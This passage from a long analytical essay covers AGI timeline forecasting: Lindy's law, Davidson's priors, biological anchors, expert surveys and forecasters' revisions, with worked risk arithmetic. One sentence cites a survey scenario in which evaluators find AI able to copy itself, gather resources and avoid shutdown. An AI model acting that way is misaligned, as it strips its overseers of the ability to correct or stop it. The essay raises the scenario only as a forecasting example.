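| 0.6 (the example) | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.105 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 (fits Greenblatt's 65%) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 (Ruthenis) | 0.7 | 0.265 | 0.053 | 0.18 |
| 0 (Byrnes, without his doubt) | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.18 |

The near-term risk varies by a factor of four, but the risk over the century stays the same because both routes lead to advanced AI by 2100 and are equally dangerous. Someone who cares mainly about the century therefore doesn't need a precise probability that language models will lead to advanced AI, provided she believes that a successor would do so by 2100 if they didn't.

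The weights also depend on how the forecaster counts systems that combine approaches. Greenblatt objected to Byrnes that developers would probably combine an early, weak version of any new algorithm with language models, so that it would blend into the existing trend. If advanced AI arrived as such a hybrid, one forecaster might credit the current approach because most of the training was still text prediction, while another might credit the successor for supplying the missing ability. Both rules are defensible, but they could produce very different weights from the same beliefs, so she should write hers down beforehand.

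Language models might also invent the successor themselves. Under the definitions used here, that counts as arrival by the successor route, but the date would depend on language models. Byrnes doubts this will happen and expects them to help researchers the way search engines and programming libraries already do. A forecaster who disagrees with him should give the successor earlier dates.

### Dating an approach that nobody has invented

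No trend line exists for an unknown algorithm, but Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander used in Astral Codex Ten, can estimate the wait for the next breakthrough from the age of the last one alone. Suppose a breakthrough remains the latest of its size for *T* years, and somebody checks at a random moment in that period, when its age is *a*. The elapsed fraction, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next breakthrough is more than *t* years away only if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since the elapsed fraction is uniform, the probability of this is also *a*/(*a* + *t*).

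The estimated wait depends on which breakthrough the forecaster measures from. Alexander lists several landmarks but calculates the wait for only two, the transformer and deep learning. The table applies the rule to most of his list.

| Last breakthrough of the required size | Age in 2026 | One-in-four chance within | Chance by 2032 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 75% | 88% |
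| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 60% | 78% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 40% | 61% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 27% | 47% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 9% | 19% |

The chance by 2032 ranges from 75% to 9%, depending almost entirely on the choice of ancestor. The top two rows are irrelevant to a successor, because changes of that size have left the large language model in place. They belong in the dates for the current approach. The remaining rows range from 40% to 9%, and the right one depends on what the forecaster thinks is wrong with language models. She should use the transformer's row if she thinks the transformer was the mistake, or a row further down if she thinks the whole approach of training many-layered networks is at fault. Alexander considers the latter unlikely, since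 the human brain is itself a neural network and deep learning seems to him a reasonable way to imitate its learning on computers.

He anticipates the objection that each discovery is harder than the last, and answers that fields attract more researchers over time, which tends to keep the interval between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, so he treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. That bound could be too short, partly because his list contains only the ideas that worked. 2026 also isn't a random moment in the life of the transformer. People are asking what will replace it because it has been so successful, and their asking is little evidence of how close the replacement is.

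The rule also estimates when the breakthrough happens, not when AGI arrives. By Alexander's account, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though he expects the next breakthrough to produce results faster. If AGI still took five years to follow, only a breakthrough by the end of 2027 could lead to it by 2032. The probability of AGI would then be 10% by 2032 and 50% by 2040 in the transformer's row, and 6% and 36% in deep learning's. A breakthrough of the right size might also not be the one needed for AGI, which would lower these figures further.

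In the worked example, if language models never lead to advanced AI, the remaining weight is 0.3 for the successor and 0.1 for neither, so the chance of arrival by 2032 is 0.3 × 0.15 / 0.4, or 11%. It rises to 34% by 2040 and 75% by 2100. These figures are close to those in deep learning's row with a five-year delay, though the example's figure for 2032 is somewhat higher. The example also gives 22% by the end of 2036, which is close to a guess by a reader in a similar discussion, who put AGI at around 20% over the next decade if current progress fizzled.

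### Davidson's prior

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to estimate when AGI will arrive while ignoring almost everything known about how AI works. He defines AGI as a program, or collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money. He asks what somebody should believe about AGI's arrival if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded.

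He treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The traditional way to handle such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from complete ignorance and therefore gives the first trial a 50% chance. Applied to AI, it implies that the founders of the field should have expected a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson considers this absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*. After *n* failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

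1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v*, which he calls the number of virtual successes, sets how quickly failure lowers the estimate. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *v* = 1, a hundred years of failure would cut a yearly chance of 1/100 to 1/200. With *v* = 10, the chance would fall only to 1/110, which he considers too small a drop.

He chooses *N* by looking at comparable undertakings. He lists eleven major scientific and technological goals, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. He also cites data on notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any given year. He calls all these comparisons weak and settles on 1/300 as his central first-trial probability, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

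With *v* = 1 there is a simple relation between this method and Alexander's. Multiplying the chances of failure over *m* further years makes most of the terms cancel, and the probability of still having no AGI is

(*n* + *N* − 1)/(*n* + *N* − 1 + *m*)

This is Lindy's law with *N* − 1 years added to the age. Lindy's law is the limiting case *N* = 1, which is even more optimistic than Laplace's rule. With *N* = 300 and the 64 years of failure up to 2020, the effective age is 363 years, and the chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%, as Davidson reports. Both methods have the same long tail. They disagree because Davidson, unlike Alexander, adds 299 imaginary years of failure to represent the usual difficulty of such projects. They also count from different dates and to different events, since Alexander counts from the last breakthrough to the next one.

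Davidson gets higher probabilities of AGI when he defines a trial as an amount of research or computing power instead of a year. Counting researchers' work gives about 8% by 2036, and counting computing power gives about 15%. His overall estimate, which also starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His high-end assumptions give 18% and 35% for those dates.

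As a forecast for language models, these figures are badly out of date. The method excludes any evidence of how close AI is to the goal, and Davidson intended it as a starting point to which people would add that evidence. For an approach that nobody has invented, a forecaster has little else to go on. But the search for a successor would start with a large field, a great deal of hardware and decades of partial results, rather than from nothing as in 1956, so his high-end inputs seem to fit it better than his central ones.

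The worked example is more optimistic than even those. If language models fail, it gives 22% by 2036, slightly above his 18%, and 75% by 2100, compared with his 35%. Adopting the example means assuming that the past decade has taught researchers a good deal about building AGI, even if language models turn out to be the wrong design.

### Why the yearly chance falls after about 2030

Companies have improved language models partly by using more computing power for each one, and they can't keep increasing it at the same rate. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) estimated that AI chips took up perhaps 15% of the capacity of chip factories. That share can double fewer than three times before it reaches 100%, after which further growth has to wait for new factories. A reader replying to Greenblatt expected the slowdown in 2030 to 2032 and thought easily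 available training data would run out at about the same time. The reader therefore wanted to move Greenblatt's condition from 2035 to one of those years, and said that if language models hadn't automated AI research by then, it would be strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm.

These are rough estimates from 2025, and a forecaster should replace them when she finds better ones. Redwood Research also expected a lag of perhaps two or three years before slower growth in computing power led to slower progress in AI. If that growth slowed in 2030, AI progress might not slow noticeably until 2032 or 2033.

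Under Davidson's method, slower growth in computing would push the dates later. In his computing version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. If that amount quadruples every year, each year has about 139 trials. If growth falls to 30% a year, the number drops to about 26, and the chance of arrival in that year falls roughly fivefold. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to develop GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵ to develop GPT-4, mostly in 2022. At 30% a year, an increase of that size would take sixteen years.

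The yearly chance would fall somewhat even if computing power kept growing at the old rate, because each year without advanced AI is evidence that the problem is one of the harder ones. Davidson's formula therefore includes the number of failures in its denominator. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives his combined results as about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. These figures give the 2020s more than twice as much probability per year as the following two decades.

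The worked example follows a similar pattern. If advanced AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year averages about 12% up to 2032, 7% from 2033 to 2040, and less than 2% for the rest of the century. A forecaster who extended the 12% rate to 2040 would put the probability of arrival by then at about 82%, instead of 73.5%.

The slowdown affects a successor less. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm needs only a consumer graphics card, researchers already have enough computing power and don't need more chip factories. Greenblatt thinks such an algorithm would first run inefficiently on a very large cluster, in which case the limit on large clusters would still matter.

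Computation also keeps getting cheaper even after the largest projects stop growing. One reader pointed out that a training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what a human brain might perform in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more people could then afford to try unusual ideas at that scale. This is a reason to spread the successor's dates over several decades rather than bunch them before 2030. How wide the spread should be also depends on how much forecasters have revised their dates in the past.

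### The case for a much longer wait

Some sceptics think that even the successor in the example arrives far too soon. In October 2025, one put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The sceptic argued that language models weren't reliable enough or good enough at learning from few examples, and that nobody knew what would replace them. Even if somebody discovered the replacement soon, the sceptic thought it extremely unlikely to go from first conception to working AGI in seven years.

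Byrnes thinks seven years could be enough. He notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that only five years passed between the first large language models in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that much of that time went into creating things that now exist, such as huge data centres and a trained workforce. He adds that all of deep learning was still a backwater in 2012.

The sceptic had a good answer to this kind of comparison. By 2025, language models had existed for seven years without becoming AGI, and most people who expected them to get there thought it would take another two to seven years. Their estimate implies that going from proof of concept to AGI takes nine to fourteen years. With a nine-year delay, Alexander's rule gives a successor no chance of reaching AGI by 2032. The chance by 2040 is 36% if the forecaster measures from the transformer and 24% if she measures from deep learning.

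Whether a successor would need that long depends partly on how much of today's infrastructure it could use. General tools for running programs on many computers would carry over, but software tuned for deep learning might not. The estimate also depends on when the forecaster starts counting. Byrnes expects superintelligence at most two years after a new approach first looks relevant to AGI, because he believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. But he expects most of the work to come before those two years start. Greenblatt doubts that a simple core would make development quick. He says that a thirty-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet developing such models took many years of research.

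The comparison with 2018 shows that 0.1% is too low, since progress that fast has happened once in recent memory. It doesn't show that such speed is typical, because language models are the one idea from that period that everybody now remembers, and most of the others failed.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that we should expect a long wait whatever happens to hardware and tools, because a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and people have found few so far. He says evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each design by whether it grew into a capable mind. This argument is hard to turn into a number because nobody knows how many ideas are missing. But if several must come one after another, a rule that uses the date of the next breakthrough will predict advanced AI too early.

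His opponent in that exchange, Abram, put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%. He pointed out that companies had changed their methods twice in four years when the old ones were running out, first by training on human ratings and then by training on problems with checkable answers. Researchers who fail can also try again. Tsvi had objected that language models need far more data than people do, and Abram replied that researchers had trained small models to the level of GPT-2 on about as much text as a person encounters. These are reasons to expect language models to overcome their limits, so they should raise the weight on the current approach, but they give little reason to expect a successor sooner.

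If the sceptics are right only about timing, the near-term risk in the example changes little, falling from 0.105 to 0.096 when every successor arrival before 2033 is removed. The century risk stays at 0.18 as long as the successor still comes before 2100. If they are right that a successor might not come this century, the century risk falls. The example gives a successor a 75% chance of arriving by 2100 if language models fail. Replacing that with Davidson's central 20% makes the probability of advanced AI by 2100 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the century risk 0.136.

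## Setting the width of the date ranges from past revisions

The worked example gives one probability for each date, but people who publish such forecasts often move their dates by a decade or more within a couple of years. Their past revisions are a good guide to how wide a date range should be. Comparing the revisions takes care, because forecasters attach their dates to different milestones. The same person may expect software to replace programmers decades before machines can do every job.

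AI forecasts have missed their dates since the field's early years. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine", better than anyone at every intellectual activity, before the century ended. Simon's claim was little more than a date, but Good also argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a still better one. That argument contains no date, so it is as strong or weak now as it was in 1965. Good also allowed for the possibility that his date was wrong, which Simon did not.

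### Biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for "transformative" AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how the forecast worked and where it went wrong. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Because nobody knew the amount, she averaged several guesses taken from biology, which she called anchors. One was based on the computing power of a human brain. Another, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of the computation in all the animal brains that ever evolved.

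She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If effective compute must grow by *k* factors of ten and grows *g*-fold each year, the wait is *k*/log₁₀ *g* years.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. By 2026 that also looked late, mainly because effective compute had grown faster than expected. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, had expected it to multiply by about 3.6 a year. A 2025 comparison by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that it had multiplied by 10.7 a year. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute has to grow by about twelve factors of ten, which would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the rate Crox found. Cotra's full model has more parts than this calculation, but the growth rate matters about as much in it. When Crox put the corrected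 rates into Davidson's version, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Roughly three quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, came from one input, the rate at which better algorithms make training more efficient. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on the real goal. Later research found the opposite, that progress is slow on easy tasks, where people have already made the obvious improvements, and much faster at the frontier.

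Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that Cotra's whole forecasting method was unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to invent a way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as people could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900. If the current approach was going to succeed only in the 2050s, he thought people would probably find a better one before then. He therefore expected a shorter wait than Cotra did, whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly.

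People still disagreed in 2026 about what had failed. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the method was sound and one number was wrong. He argues that no new paradigm had appeared, that the scaling trends had mostly held, and that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error because deep learning succeeded quickly. Critics reply that the reasoning models of 2024, which do extra computation before they answer, were the kind of invention Yudkowsky had in mind and explain much of the speed-up. Alexander regards them as a kink in the trend, too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude.

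The critics also object to the anchors. They suspect that the evolutionary estimate has no bearing on AI, because nematode worms account for nearly all of it. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the human brain anchor barely changes the result. This supports the result more than it supports averaging the anchors, because two irrelevant estimates can cancel out by luck.

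Reasoning models belong to the current approach as defined here, so Cotra's median was about twenty years too late even without a change of approach. Her model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified one reason for this overconfidence. The model used fixed values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges.

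### The same questions, asked again

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with mostly the same questions. The best-known milestone in the surveys is unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to results quoted in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a date of 2047 from the October 2023 survey, thirteen years earlier than in 2022.

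According to AI Impacts, the two surveys were only fourteen months apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them and are probably the main cause of the change. But some of it could come from asking different people, since the number of participants grew from 738 to 2,778 and the number of publication venues from two to six.

The surveys also directly test whether researchers keep risk and dates apart. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question had no deadline, so an earlier arrival should change the answer very little. The median answer was about 5% in 2022. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that it was 5% again in 2023, with a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people. The median stayed the same even though researchers had brought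 their dates forward by thirteen years.

People who separate the two would answer this way, but the test is weak. Respondents like round numbers, so someone whose estimate moved from 4% to 6% might write 5% both times. Many may never have connected the question to their dates. Less time to prepare should also have raised the risk a little, but the median doesn't show an increase. Answers depend far more on who is asked than on when. The same publication reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of this question before the event began. Grace and colleagues also found that, depending on the survey's wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

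Wording has an even larger effect on the dates. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been close. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the 50% dates as 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. The 63-year gap is almost five times the revision between the two surveys. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task typically answered twenty years ahead, but those asked for the probability within twenty years typically said 30%.

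Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and recommends quoting both dates instead of a single median. Even this range doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Dates for different milestones have to be kept separate, as an older survey shows. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from around 2013 that asked several groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The gap between that 2040 and the 2060 from AI Impacts' 2022 survey doesn't show that experts moved their dates twenty years later in a decade, because the two surveys asked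 different people about different milestones. Carrying out most professions as well as a typical person is a much lower bar than doing every task at lower cost.

The 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, contains one of the largest misses on record. In December 2024, the typical researcher did not expect AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, the same month the survey came out.

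### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its authors, moved their dates later over the rest of that year. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months later, their medians had moved earlier, to mid 2028 and mid 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

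Kokotajlo had changed two inputs, both concerning METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Based on new models, he estimated that the horizon doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, which shortens the wait along a steady trend by 27%. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone shortens the wait by about half a year.

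In August 2026 the group added other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A method based on revenue and the older method based on time horizons gave similar dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident.

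Within three months they had to revise again. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. By the group's calculation, AI alone multiplied the pace by 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of an acceleration that large by then had been less than 4%.

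All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had been the end of 2028. They give a chance of between 35% and 65% that a later milestone, AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything, will arrive before 2028.

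The agreement between the three methods in August was weak evidence because all three set the endpoint differently within the same model, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in how that model represented AI speeding up its own development. The surprise in November is evidence of such a mistake. Suppose a forecaster had given a looser model a 10% chance of being right, and the looser model gave the acceleration a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the original. The likelihood ratio is 5, so her probability for the looser model should rise from 10% to about 36%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

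The date ranges did better than the model's forecast of the pace. In August, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for the automated coder were January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070, so his range already included arrival well before his median of January 2030.

Most other people who have published several forecasts also brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. They were reacting to the same news, so the average of their forecasts is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent.

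### A panel and a scorecard

A larger group expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

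These dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The closest milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is at least as demanding, yet the group gives it about a 50% chance before 2028. Different definitions can't explain a gap this large. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but its members would have had to change their minds enormously in that time to close the gap.

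*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement among them. One person's range leaves out the disagreement. If variation means variance, a range that covers the whole panel's uncertainty has to be about √2, or 1.4, times as wide as a typical member's. A forecaster who has no reason to trust herself over the other experts should widen her range by about that much.

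Most forecasters have predicted slower AI progress than occurred, judging by questions that have already resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and others' forecasts against what happened in the preceding eighteen months. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

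| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
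| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead took six to eighteen months. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

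This is good evidence that people underestimated the current approach, but it covers only eighteen months, and most of the measures are a long way from arrival. Nearly everyone was right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A forecaster should move her dates a good deal because of this record if her milestone is a high score on a hard test, but less if it is AI running a company by itself.

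One of Todd's explanations for his errors is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. Because neither trend leads to the halfway point, someone unsure which will continue should extend both and give each a probability, which produces a wider range than a single compromise.

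### How wide a range the record supports

A change of thirteen years matters more to a forecast of fifteen years than to a forecast of a century, so the table measures each revision relative to the wait that remained when the forecaster made it. The last column divides the old wait by the new one.

| Forecaster and date of revision | Milestone | Old median | New median | Remaining wait | Factor |
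|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2053 | 2040 | 31 years to 18 | 1.7 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2060 | 2047 | 37 years to 24 | 1.5 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | 5.8 years to 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | 3.6 years to 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | 2.1 years to 1.1 or less | 1.9 or more |

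The factors are surprisingly similar for such different milestones and lengths of time. They are also a biased sample, because people remember large revisions more than small ones. The AI researchers' date, for example, moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

A forecaster's range has to cover the revisions she expects to make. Suppose she is sure she will soon revise her median wait by a factor of 1.6, and thinks the revision is equally likely to be up or down. If she revises it down, she will then give a 50% chance to arrival within the shorter wait, so she must already give that at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. By the same reasoning, she must give at least 25% to a wait longer than 1.6 times her current median. The middle half of her range should therefore stretch at least from her current median divided by 1.6 to her current median multiplied by 1.6.

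The LEAP experts' dates pass this check. Their median wait from 2026 is 24 years, and their quartiles of 13 and 39 years differ from the median by factors of 1.8 and 1.6. The worked example narrowly fails. Interpolating linearly between its dates gives the current approach a median wait of 3.75 years from the end of 2026. Its probability reaches 75% after 5.6 years, but the check requires at least 6.

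Correcting this makes little difference to the risk. Making every wait for language models 1.6 times as long lowers their chance of arriving by 2032, assuming they are first, from 0.8 to 0.5. Dividing every wait by 1.6 raises it to 0.89. Weighting the two cases equally gives a chance of about 0.7, which lowers the near-term risk from 0.105 to 0.092 and leaves the century risk at 0.18. Reasonable changes to the route weights moved the near-term risk by much more than this, so the example can still use 0.8.

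The factor of 1.6 is a minimum for anyone forecasting several years ahead, because revisions accumulate. Correcting the inputs to the biological anchors method moved its forecast from 2053 to about 2030. Measured from 2026, that shortens the wait from 27 years to about four, a factor of almost seven.

None of the revisions in the table concerns a successor to the current approach. Simon's and Good's 1965 forecasts are the closest precedents for dating an approach that nobody has invented, because nobody had a working method then. Both forecasts gave dates that were far too early. A forecaster should therefore widen the successor's date range more than the current approach's, mostly toward later dates, even though recent forecasts of language models gave dates that were too late.

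### Which revisions to expect

Every revision in the table brought the date forward. Carlsmith has worked out when it is fair to say that forecasters should have seen such revisions coming. A consistent forecaster can often predict which way she will change her mind, but she can't expect her probability to change on average, because her present probability has to equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is.

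In his example, somebody is 80% sure that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her probability today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. She will probably become more worried, but her estimate would rise by only 8 points if the model is that capable and fall by 32 if it isn't, so the average change she should expect is zero.

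This requirement also means that a probability has at most a 1/*x* chance of ever being multiplied by *x*, since otherwise the average of its future values would exceed its present value. Someone who puts an event at 1% should think there is less than a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and less than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

Carlsmith applies the rule to himself. He had not clearly received evidence strong enough to justify more than doubling his original estimate of 5%. But that estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if people built the dangerous kind of system, and he expected that facing such a machine would frighten him much more than an 8% risk should. He concluded that his first number had been too low, and that in such cases it is better to say "oops" than to defend an old estimate for the sake of consistency.

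He also describes a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile before the place where it would have been. If the passengers pass that point without seeing a sign, the risk rises only to 10%, as they should have expected. Similarly, the century risk in the worked example is 0.18 now and would rise only to 0.2 if arrival before 2100 became certain. A forecaster who jumped to 0.5 as arrival came closer would have changed her mind about the danger as well as the date, and she would need a separate reason for that.

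Median dates can also drift predictably. Nine years after the transformer, Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for a breakthrough. If another year passes without one, the median wait becomes ten years, counted from a year later, so the median date is now two years later. Someone who uses the rule should expect this shift every year without a breakthrough, and it isn't evidence of carelessness.

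Reversals like the AI Futures Project's are harder to judge. A consistent forecaster at 50% can have at most a 71% chance of falling to 30%, and then at most a 60% chance of rising back to 50%. The chance of making both moves can therefore be as high as 43%, so one such reversal is unremarkable. But one of Carlsmith's readers calculated that ten swings from 20% to 30% and back should have less than a 0.5% chance of happening, so a forecaster who makes them is probably reacting to noise.

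By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who takes a stall seriously should expect a run of small increases. The worked example gives a 52.5% chance that the forecast AI arrives by 2032, and an 11% chance if language models never lead to it. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that evidence over the next two years will convince her that they never will. If she does not see that evidence, her probability should rise to (0.525 − 0.2 × 0.11)/0.8, or about 63%. She should expect this increase four times out of five, and it is no reason to stop preparing for the large fall to 11%.

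## Asking conditional questions before the evidence arrives

That 11% is a conditional forecast, which the forecaster can work out now or after progress seems to have stalled. If she waits, she will already know which answer suits her. She can then keep her old dates by deciding that she always expected a successor to turn up quickly, or stop worrying by deciding that language models were the only serious route.

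The same news can often support opposite conclusions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people worried about AI how they would react if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One would have raised their estimate of the risk by ten points, because dangerous AI would be closer. Another would have been a bit less worried, because testing would have been good enough to reveal the problem. A third couldn't tell which effect would be larger. All three answers are reasonable, so someone who waited for the finding before answering could have picked any of them.

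People also find it hard to say afterwards whether a result changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents to test a disputed question. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Written forecasts would have shown whose beliefs had shifted and by how much, though they would not have settled the theoretical disputes.

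### Three numbers and a check

For each condition, the forecaster should write down three probabilities:

- *q*, the chance that the condition holds
- *p*₁, her forecast if it holds
- *p*₀, her forecast if it fails

Her unconditional forecast *p* must then equal their weighted average:

*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

The consistency rule that Carlsmith applied to changes of mind also applies to a single piece of news. A forecaster's current risk estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would give after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. One participant in the study put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 22.9%. The participant gave a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities, and put the risk at 30.5% if they did and 19.4% if they didn't. The weighted average is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which matches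 the participant's overall estimate.

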